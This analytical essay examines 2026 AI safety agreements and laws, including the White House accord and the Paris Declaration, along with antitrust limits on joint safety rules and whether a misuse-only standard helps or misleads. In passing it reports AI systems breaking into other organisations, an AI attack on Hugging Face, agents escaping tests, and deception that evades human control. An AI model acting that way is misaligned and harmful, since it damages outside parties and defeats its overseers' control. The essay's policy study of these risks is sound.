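Meta and Nvidia signed, although Zuckerberg had argued against a coordinated approach two weeks earlier and the Nvidia framework on METR's list had no category for misalignment. They could sign because the accord makes each company responsible for its own technology and sets no joint limit on the pace of development, which is close to Zuckerberg's position. Amodei could sign because the accord covers training as well as finished products and brings in outside evaluators, both part of what he had asked for. Their agreement fits Sunstein's description of people who accept the same rules for different reasons, and it concerns alignment, the subject on which they were supposed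 to be furthest apart.

The wording on alignment is loose, however. It appears in a sentence about cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, so a company could read it narrowly and monitor only whether its models might do harm in those areas. The company might then miss an AI system that tampered with the training of its successors. The phrase "areas like" allows a wider reading, but nobody is responsible for deciding which reading applies. The main passages do not mention people losing the ability to correct or stop a system, and they set no level of danger at which a company must halt its work.

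The wording on misuse is hardly more exact. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method. A company would meet the requirement whether its auditor spent months trying to get a model to help with a virus or a week reviewing documents.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Several people who attended the ceremony did not sign, including Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies have safety frameworks that cover weapons and hacking, so their absence from the list of signatories does not show that they reject the accord's provisions on those risks.

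### Paris and Dumfries House

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of November 9, 2026 (full text from the Government of the Netherlands, 2026) is the clearest voluntary statement on both misuse and misalignment. Its signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, with particular attention to misuse, including in hacking and weapons, and to "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control".

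The developers who signed also promised to install mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use. This covers the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face, which was never on sale. However, the declaration does not define when developers must use these mechanisms.

The Dutch government lists nine governments as signatories, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counts six governments and ten companies, and says the declaration remains open to new signatures. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed. Google's absence probably doesn't reflect doubts about loss of control, because Google had already signed the European code that lists that risk.

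Some of the companies that signed publish open-weight models. They acknowledged the danger that people will remove safeguards, including by "abliteration", which means editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. They also affirmed the benefits of open release and accepted no specific duty to prevent such removal. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the text lacked enforcement power, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The signatories promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, but any penalty would have to come from those authorities.

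The Dumfries House Principles followed on December 4. King Charles III had invited AI industry leaders to Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts private policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on a shared text. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* describes ten principles that call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and for humans to always remain in control. Developers are to address unintended consequences, including "potential existential risks".

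The principles use stronger language about the stakes than any of the earlier agreements, and representatives of Nvidia, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. But they commit the companies to very little. According to IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026), the principles do not aim to prescribe a regulatory system and are meant to help people judge their choices. A company could agree that humans must stay in control and still disagree with its rivals about whether any AI system threatens that. British officials hope for a firmer commitment, and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants world leaders to approve a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027.

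### A standards body without a regulator

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want to move from promises to a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the effort on September 15. Two weeks later, Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that the companies had a tentative name for the body and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not verified that report. The companies had not publicly launched the body by early December, so accounts that treat it as already operating are premature.

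The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would write rules for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Its founders have not said how it would enforce them, or whether the tests would cover loss of control as well as misuse. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and the Chinese laboratories are not part of the reported plan. OpenAI and Google publish some open-weight models, but the companies that depend most on open release would have no say in rules that might prevent them from continuing it.

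The plan is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA has power over brokers because federal law requires nearly all brokerage firms that deal with the public to belong to it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises its work. A broker that FINRA expels loses most of its business, but an AI company that disliked a ruling by the Standards Authority could leave.

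According to Stan, the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Federal oversight would have provided a means of enforcement, and it could also have protected the companies from antitrust claims. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not forbid the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions, because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the power to supervise them. Companies that write rules for themselves without a supervisor can't rely on that protection.

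### What rivals may agree on

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a plain agreement to fix prices or limit output without considering its benefits. They judge most other cooperation by weighing its benefits to competition against the harm. A concern for safety does not excuse a restriction. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

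Alder and Birch, the invented companies with the same weapons filter, would face little legal risk if they told each other about a new jailbreak. Each would fix its own model, and customers would lose nothing. If they agreed not to release stronger models before June, customers might get new products later than they would have under competition. The second agreement might prevent more harm, but it would be much harder to defend in court.

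Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* makes roughly the same distinction. Sharing reports of incidents, malicious uses, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission approved in 2014. Discussing release timing, investment in training, conditions of deployment, technical standards and the pace of innovation comes closer to the limit of what antitrust law allows.

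A common misuse floor would set technical standards and conditions of deployment, which are among the riskier subjects for competitors to agree on under antitrust law. It would be easier to defend if it required a result, such as resisting a list of known attacks, and let each company release a model as soon as it passed. A floor that required every developer to monitor its users' accounts would exclude open-weight models, and their developers could claim that the large closed companies had designed it to remove cheaper rivals. In a similar case in the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting to keep plastic conduit out of an influential building code, and the US Supreme Court refused to shield them from an antitrust claim.

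*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in September that companies would need a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations and that government mediation would help. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption. The next day, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

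In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on September 18, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company that makes Grok, illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an order to stop. Their complaint, which contains no leaked documents, treats Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. It cites his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating.

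That evidence has obvious gaps. Musk's three words of approval did not commit him to anything, and a company may lawfully slow down by itself. The plaintiffs could present Anthropic's later decision to postpone its next model as part of a pact, but Amodei has said that the company had simply raised its own standard. A court would need evidence that the companies had agreed to act together.

The plaintiffs claim that the slowdown made subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If ten million subscribers had each lost $2 a month for three months, the damages would be $60 million, or $180 million after tripling. That is 180 times California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, so even a weak case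 may make lawyers cautious about joint safety rules.

AI companies have since asked for more than Amodei's narrow waiver. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports that they approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chairman, had said in September that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the largest companies from competition. His predecessor, Lina Khan, thought existing laws were sufficient. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it.

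The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern, and the department was considering new guidance. The department can already review a proposed arrangement and tell the companies whether it intends to challenge it. This review would suit a misuse floor, which companies could write down and submit in advance. Guidance would not bind private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*, though a judge might find it persuasive, and only Congress can create a new exemption. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that existing statutes protect companies only in part. For example, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits damages for joint ventures that notify the government but does not make them immune. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether companies needed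 clearer guidance.

Antitrust law leaves companies room to cooperate on loss of control. Sharing reports of agents that escaped a test, or developing a common test for deception, carries about the same antitrust risk as sharing jailbreaks. Legal trouble begins when companies agree to slow down together, the remedy that people most worried about loss of control tend to want.

### Where loss of control appears

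The table puts the agreements and laws together. The absences are the most notable ones, and some of the organisations may join later.

| Agreement or law | Who joined, or whom the law covers | Notable absences | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Seven American companies at first | Chinese laboratories | Biology and hacking | Self-replication | None in law |
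| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | xAI, Nvidia, Chinese laboratories | Yes | Possibly, as a dangerous capability | None published |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 companies at first, including Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI | Each company decides | Each company decides | None |
| EU code of practice, 2025 | Most leading American developers and Mistral AI; xAI for one chapter | Meta | Weapons and hacking | Named as a separate risk | Fines under the AI Act |
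| California's SB 53, in force 2026 | Large developers | Smaller developers | Weapons; hacking only without human oversight | Evading control | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia | Microsoft, Amazon | Hacking, biology, chemistry | "Alignment" and unintended hacking | None in law |
| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and others, with nine governments | Google, Meta, the US and China | Weapons and hacking | Both named | Left to national authorities |
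| Standards Authority, planned | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Chinese laboratories | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch | Meta and xAI not named among those present | Not prominent at the launch | Human control and "existential risks" | None |

Companies agreed to test for one form of loss of control as early as 2023, and by the end of 2025 both the European code and the California law covered loss of control alongside weapons. The attack on Hugging Face led the voluntary agreements of 2026 to address it more openly, but the agreements Meta signed use weaker wording than the laws. The White House accord refers to alignment and unintended hacking, while the European code covers people losing the ability to direct or shut down a model.

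The voluntary texts are no more exact about misuse. None sets a common threshold for dangerous help with a virus or a cyberattack, or specifies how many requests for such help a company must block. The accord's signatories agreed to watch for biological and chemical threats, but left each company to decide what counted as one.

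## Does a misuse-only agreement help or mislead?

An agreement that set a single misuse threshold and specified what every company had to block would be more precise than anything developers have signed. Supporters hope it would protect people while the debate about loss of control continues. Critics expect the companies to write down what they already do, and the public to wrongly conclude that AI is safe in general.

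### The case for a common floor

The argument in favour depends on four premises:

1. The companies accept the same rule, whatever their reasons.
2. The rule adds protection beyond what each company would provide by itself.
3. It covers enough models to matter.
4. It takes nothing away from work on other risks.

If all four are true, the agreement makes some people safer and leaves nobody worse off. Supporters also claim that working together on an easy subject develops the testers, auditors and trust needed for a hard one. The argument doesn't depend on this claim, but the claim matters a great deal to anyone who thinks loss of control is the larger danger.

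So far the companies' frameworks have more topics in common than rules. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Each framework received between 0% (no mention) and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

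No framework scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for misuse safeguards, such as a limit on how often jailbreaks may succeed. None of the companies has published a number, so they have no shared one to adopt.

These scores rate companies' documents, and their conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the model report that would have contained the test results its framework promised. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. Other raters disagree about the ranking. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch put it far below. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The scores are most useful for showing what companies have and haven't been willing to put in writing.

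### What companies do without a shared rule

A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A rule could therefore require much more of most companies using only provisions that at least one company has already written.

How much a rule adds also depends on what would happen without it, and several companies have been loosening their frameworks. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose hacking results exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Google DeepMind merged two hacking thresholds that had included quantitative benchmarks into one without any. It also began allowing itself to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that of its competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues caution that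 such changes might reflect learning, but neither company explained them well enough for outsiders to tell.

Anthropic did explain its February 2026 rewrite, which dropped the promise to pause and removed hacking from the categories in its main policy. The earlier version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival developed a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's contribution to the total risk would then be small. The company with the highest score therefore found a unilateral promise too burdensome to keep, at least in writing.

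Anterola and colleagues describe how such changes happen. Because outsiders can't easily compare thresholds, a company can weaken its conditions while claiming to be as careful as its competitors, who then come under pressure to follow. A common minimum would let outsiders see which companies had dropped below it.

This is the best evidence for the second premise. A rule that only froze the practice of early 2025 would have stopped some of these changes. However, Anthropic restricted its Mythos models and postponed its next model when no published rule required it to, so the weaker wording may have reduced protection less than the text alone suggests.

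The weaker premise is that the agreement would cover enough developers. Stelling and colleagues count six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework and had not done so. Alibaba and DeepSeek never made that promise. Minimum safeguards shared by the leading closed services would mostly give defenders a few months before open-weight models catch up, which helps only if defenders use the time.

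### Whether the easy subject prepares companies for the hard one

Some safeguards built under a misuse agreement would be useful against any danger. An auditor with access to a company's logs can find both a filter that somebody switched off and an agent that broke into another firm. But a virologist who tests whether a chatbot gives dangerous laboratory advice learns little about whether it would deceive its developer.

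The frameworks' scores suggest that an agreement would help more with governance than with risk analysis. The median score on governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, was 20%, but a company that copied its peers' best provisions would reach 75%. On risk analysis, copying the best provisions would bring a company to only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could improve governance by adopting methods that banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago, while risk analysis may need methods that nobody has invented. An agreement can spread known methods quickly, and although it can't supply missing ones, it could fund research into them.

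The White House accord, with its internal checks, outside auditors and board committees, is a partial test of this. Among the six signatories, only OpenAI's framework had described a board committee for these risks in any detail by the end of 2025. None of the six scored above 25% for internal audit, and OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia scored zero. On paper, then, the accord called for measures new to most of its signatories, and all of these measures would also be useful against misaligned systems. But it has a serious gap, because its four layers of control include no promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, and all twelve frameworks scored 0% for that promise.

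Evidence of growing trust is harder to find. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. These meetings could help participants learn who keeps their commitments, but a reluctant company could also use them to slow progress.

### The least willing party

The first argument against the floor is about bargaining. In 1980 the political scientist Arild Underdal, writing about how governments managed fishing in the North-East Atlantic, proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) sets out his reasoning. Countries act together mainly by agreement, each looks after its own interests, and each can refuse. If they judge a proposal only on its own merits, they will do no more than the least enthusiastic important party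 accepts.

Underdal added the qualification that arguments, payments or political pressure can move a reluctant party. He later wrote that only indispensable parties have a real veto.

Suppose the strictest rules that Alder, Birch and Cedar, the invented companies from earlier, would accept require their filters to stop 99%, 95% and 60% of dangerous requests, respectively. If all three must agree, the rule will be 60%. Even this low standard would triple the share of dangerous requests that Cedar blocks if its filter currently stops only 20%. We can use Underdal's law to predict where the parties will probably settle, but whether the settlement changes anything depends on how far the least willing party was from it beforehand.

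Alder and Birch could instead adopt 95% without Cedar. Whether Cedar has a real veto then depends on how many attackers would switch to its model. Cedar's participation is nearly indispensable for stopping a skilled group that can easily switch models.

Hovi and Sprinz think people apply the law too widely, and two of the limits they identify bear on AI. One is that some bodies decide by majority. European governments were stuck over catalytic converters for small cars in the late 1980s while each had a veto, and agreed on an ambitious standard after the rule changed to majority voting. An AI standards body could write majority voting into its constitution but might rarely use it. In a database of international environmental regimes, the formal rules required unanimity or consensus in 47% of cases, but the parties decided that way in practice in 79%.

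The other limit is that once a rule exists, if changing it requires everyone's consent, the party that most wants it can block its removal. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have prevented the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in force, no member could lift them alone. The same requirement could keep a minimum misuse standard from being weakened, but only if companies can't easily leave the agreement, as any signatory of the White House accord currently can.

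Hovi and Sprinz also show that the order of proposals can decide the result, which matters to companies considering whether to accept a misuse-only text now. If one company prefers a broad agreement that covers loss of control, another prefers a misuse-only one, and both would rather have either than none, the text they vote on second will pass. The company that prefers it can reject the first text, knowing that its rival will then accept the second.

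The ambitious company is wise to refuse a misuse-only agreement only if its rival would rather sign a broad text than have no agreement. Meta's signature on an accord that mentions alignment is some evidence that it would, at least when the wording is loose. The rival might still refuse a detailed text on loss of control, and a company that held out for one could end up with no agreement on weapons either.

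### Why good compliance proves little

Companies that sign will probably report that they are keeping their promises. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explain why such reports would tell us very little. They were responding to scholars who had noticed that countries mostly obey treaties, even without penalties, and had concluded that penalties matter less than people think.

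They draw a comparison with a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts. The orchestras in her district rehearse much less than they used to but make no more mistakes than orchestras elsewhere, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She hasn't noticed that her orchestras now choose easier music. Governments similarly tend to choose treaties they can keep.

Downs and colleagues look at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes the parties depart from what they would otherwise have done. The SALT II arms treaty, for instance, cut the number of launchers but allowed the two sides' nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. Its limits closely matched what both countries were already planning.

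A hypothetical example shows how depth and compliance can differ for AI. Four companies get equal numbers of dangerous requests and block 95%, 95%, 80% and 40% of them, an average of 77.5%.

| Rule | What happens | Companies complying | Average blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block at least 40% | Nobody changes anything | 4 of 4 | 77.5% |
| Block at least 80% | The weakest company improves to 80% | 4 of 4 | 87.5% |
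| Block at least 90% | One company improves to 90%, the weakest ignores the rule | 3 of 4 | 80% |

Every company complies with the 40% rule, but it achieves nothing. The 90% rule protects people slightly better, even though one company violates it. The 80% rule is best, but only because the weakest company, which has the most to lose, complies with it.

Deeper agreements also need stronger enforcement, according to Downs and colleagues. In their model, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on any treaty that lowers them. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation grows faster than the treaty's benefits. To sustain a 5% cut, each country must be ready to retaliate for two periods after a violation. Even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

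Several AI companies have clauses that let them relax their safeguards if a rival does. These clauses resemble retaliatory tariffs, though they are a poor deterrent. A tariff hurts the country that cheated, but if Anthropic weakened a biology filter in response to a careless competitor, the competitor would lose little and most of the added danger would fall on the public.

A more ambitious rule would also bring more cheating, so a strict misuse floor would need inspectors. The demanding Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% bigger than announced. Downs and colleagues think the treaty's vagueness on some terms doesn't explain violations that large.

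Downs and colleagues object to treating the success of a shallow agreement as proof that deeper ones will be equally easy, not to shallow agreements themselves. For AI, their argument gives us a reason to doubt that cooperation on an easy subject leads naturally to cooperation on a hard one. It doesn't show that the easy agreement does harm, and the critics need two more premises to show that.

### Mistaking the part for the whole

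One of these is that the public and lawmakers will mistake a narrow standard for safety in general. The wording of the White House accord gives this some support, since it states that the four layers of control will give the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended". That claim goes far beyond what an auditor could support by checking whether a company watches for certain threats. In the two months before the accord, several signatories had admitted that their models had broken into other organisations.

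Lawmakers have mostly avoided this mistake. California's law and the European code both cover loss of control, although most of the companies' frameworks didn't name it. Republic World reports that the accord's signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If that happens, legislators could copy its loose wording on alignment unchanged.

The US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, is a better example for the critics. It was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the department renamed it and told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on taking office, had listed weapons, hacking and a third concern, that a model might evade human control through deception. The new remit mentioned covert malicious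 behaviour only in foreign adversaries' systems.

The wording narrowed because a new administration wanted less regulation and a centre that helped American companies compete, not because of an industry agreement on misuse. The old institute's main draft guidance for developers, from July 2024, was already about managing misuse risk. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for research into controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, and gave CAISI a part in it.

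Britain made a similar change with a different result. Its AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Within six months it had launched a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. An agency with a security label can evidently still address misalignment.

The word "demonstrable" still has a drawback, because a centre with that instruction starts covering a new threat only after something has gone wrong. Before July 2026, an official could reasonably have said that nobody had demonstrated a swarm of AI agents attacking an outside company. Afterwards, the same remit would cover such an attack. The delay is tolerable for stolen credentials but much less so for harm that nobody can reverse.

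### Whether contested risks lose attention

The critics' last premise is that a narrow standard draws effort away from the dangers it leaves out. The frameworks' scores seem at first to support this premise. The table gives the range of scores for the three kinds of protective measure.

| Measures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Security against theft of the model | 0% | 74% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 10% | 40% |
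| Measures against loss of control | 0% | 30% |

The median score for loss of control was 6%, so even the company with the weakest misuse safeguards scored higher on misuse than a typical company did on loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that companies mostly described research they intended to do. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches" for its higher misalignment level, and set no limit on how much misalignment risk it would accept.

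These scores predate any common misuse standard, so such a standard can't have caused the gap. More likely, the gap exists because people know how to build a filter but don't yet know how to show that a capable model isn't deceiving them. Cohere gave a similar reason for leaving autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, saying that studies of these risks lacked mature methods.

A misuse-only agreement could still draw attention away from misalignment in subtler ways. Officials and companies prefer dangers they can measure, and a successful agreement on measurable ones could strengthen that preference. Testing for virology questions takes time that testers could spend elsewhere, and legislators rarely return quickly to a subject they think they have dealt with. These effects are plausible, but there is little direct evidence of their size.

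Recent events are mostly evidence against the critics' view. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a misuse category from its policy and Meta added loss of control to its framework. After the attack on Hugging Face, the accord and the Paris Declaration both addressed misaligned behaviour alongside misuse. Attention seems to have depended more on incidents and the views of company leaders than on the scope of earlier agreements. If companies signed a detailed misuse standard after a year with few incidents, the evidence might be more favourable to the critics.

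### How the ozone treaties deepened

Supporters of a modest start can point to the treaties protecting the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In the 1985 Vienna Convention, governments promised to cooperate on research and share information about chemicals that might damage the layer, but they did not promise any cuts. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), by the end of the 1990s. By 1992 they had agreed to end almost all CFC production by 1996.

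Downs and colleagues use the same treaty, the Montreal Protocol, as an example of a shallow agreement. They cite economists who concluded that it mainly codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make, and note that most of the reductions came before countries ratified it. Polluters may have made some of those cuts because they expected the treaty, and these are hard to separate from cuts they would have made anyway. Even if the economists are right about the first reductions, a near-total ban within nine years was a much larger commitment than a 50 percent cut by 1999.

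Several things made that possible:

- Two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported severe thinning of the ozone layer over Antarctica. Later research tied it firmly to CFCs.
- A small number of companies made most of the chemicals. The largest, DuPont, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it expected to sell the substitutes.
- Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside, so staying out became expensive.
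- From 1990, rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones change over.
- The treaties contained ways to tighten themselves. Hovi and Sprinz note that the Vienna Convention allows a three-fourths majority to adopt an amendment if consensus fails, though an amendment binds only countries that accept it. The Montreal Protocol went further and let a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts for everyone, provided its members accounted for at least half of consumption.

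The trade restrictions fit Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper cooperation needs stronger enforcement. The voting rule is the kind of exception to Underdal's law that Hovi and Sprinz describe. Governments usually reached consensus anyway, but a reluctant government bargains differently when the others could outvote it.

AI developers have only some of these advantages. A few companies make the most capable models, and the attack on Hugging Face was a public warning, although a much less conclusive one than the ozone hole. Misalignment has no equivalent of the substitute chemicals, because no company can yet buy or sell a way to make a powerful model reliably aligned. Misuse has a closer equivalent, since better filters already exist and a company could license them. No one has made it expensive to stay outside an AI agreement, though governments could do so by buying only from companies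 that meet the floor. The accord's regular meetings have no voting rule.

The ozone treaties also deepened mainly by demanding more against the same danger, whereas supporters of a misuse floor hope it will help with a different one. The ozone treaties did extend to a different danger once. CFC makers had switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, and in 2016 governments amended the Montreal Protocol to cut those too, using the same reporting system and fund. This supports the claim that institutions built for one problem can take on another, but the amendment came 29 years after the original protocol and applied the same kind of limit to the same industry. The closest parallel in AI would be extending rules on logging, containment and incident reports from misuse testing to misaligned agents. Rules about which questions a chatbot may answer would be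 harder to extend.

### How to tell a floor from a ratification

An agreement can either ratify what its members already do or set a floor, meaning that at least one developer behaves differently because of it. To tell which, outsiders need to know what each company did before and after signing, and the reason for any change.

FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs, in which Grok and Gemini were far easier to break than the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models, could serve as a baseline for misuse safeguards. If companies agreed that a model must withstand the attacks in that test, Anthropic and OpenAI might not have to change anything, while xAI and Google would. It would be encouraging if a later test found Grok much harder to break, but safeguards might be improving everywhere. The evidence that the agreement helped would be stronger if models from developers outside it had improved less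 over the same period.

Why a company acted is harder to establish than what it did. Meta delayed its Muse agent and Anthropic postponed its next model without any common rule, so neither decision is evidence that such a rule works. Stronger evidence would be a release that a company held back because the model failed the common test, or spending that managers had refused staff until the rule required it. An auditor could look for plans that a company wrote before negotiations began. If a new filter was already scheduled, the agreement deserves little credit for it.

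A rule can also work by preventing a change, which leaves less evidence. Suppose a company wants to delete a threshold that its newest model has crossed, as xAI did with the thresholds in its draft, but keeps it because the common rule contains the same threshold. Companies could make these cases easier to find by publishing a log of every change to their safeguards, with reasons, and by letting auditors see rejected proposals.

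Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Anthropic had no clearly documented board committee for these risks in 2025. As a first check on the White House accord, outsiders can ask whether each company now has one and whether that committee has ever sent a problem back to be fixed.

Companies need to check whether a misuse-only agreement draws effort away from misalignment, as critics fear. Before signing, they could record how many staff and how much computing they devote to detecting and containing misaligned systems, then report the same figures each year. If those figures fell after signing while spending on misuse rose, that would be evidence for the critics' view. The agreement could also state that it doesn't cover loss of control and set a date for returning to the subject. The Montreal Protocol required governments to review the science at least every four years from 1990, but AI companies would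 need to do so several times a year.
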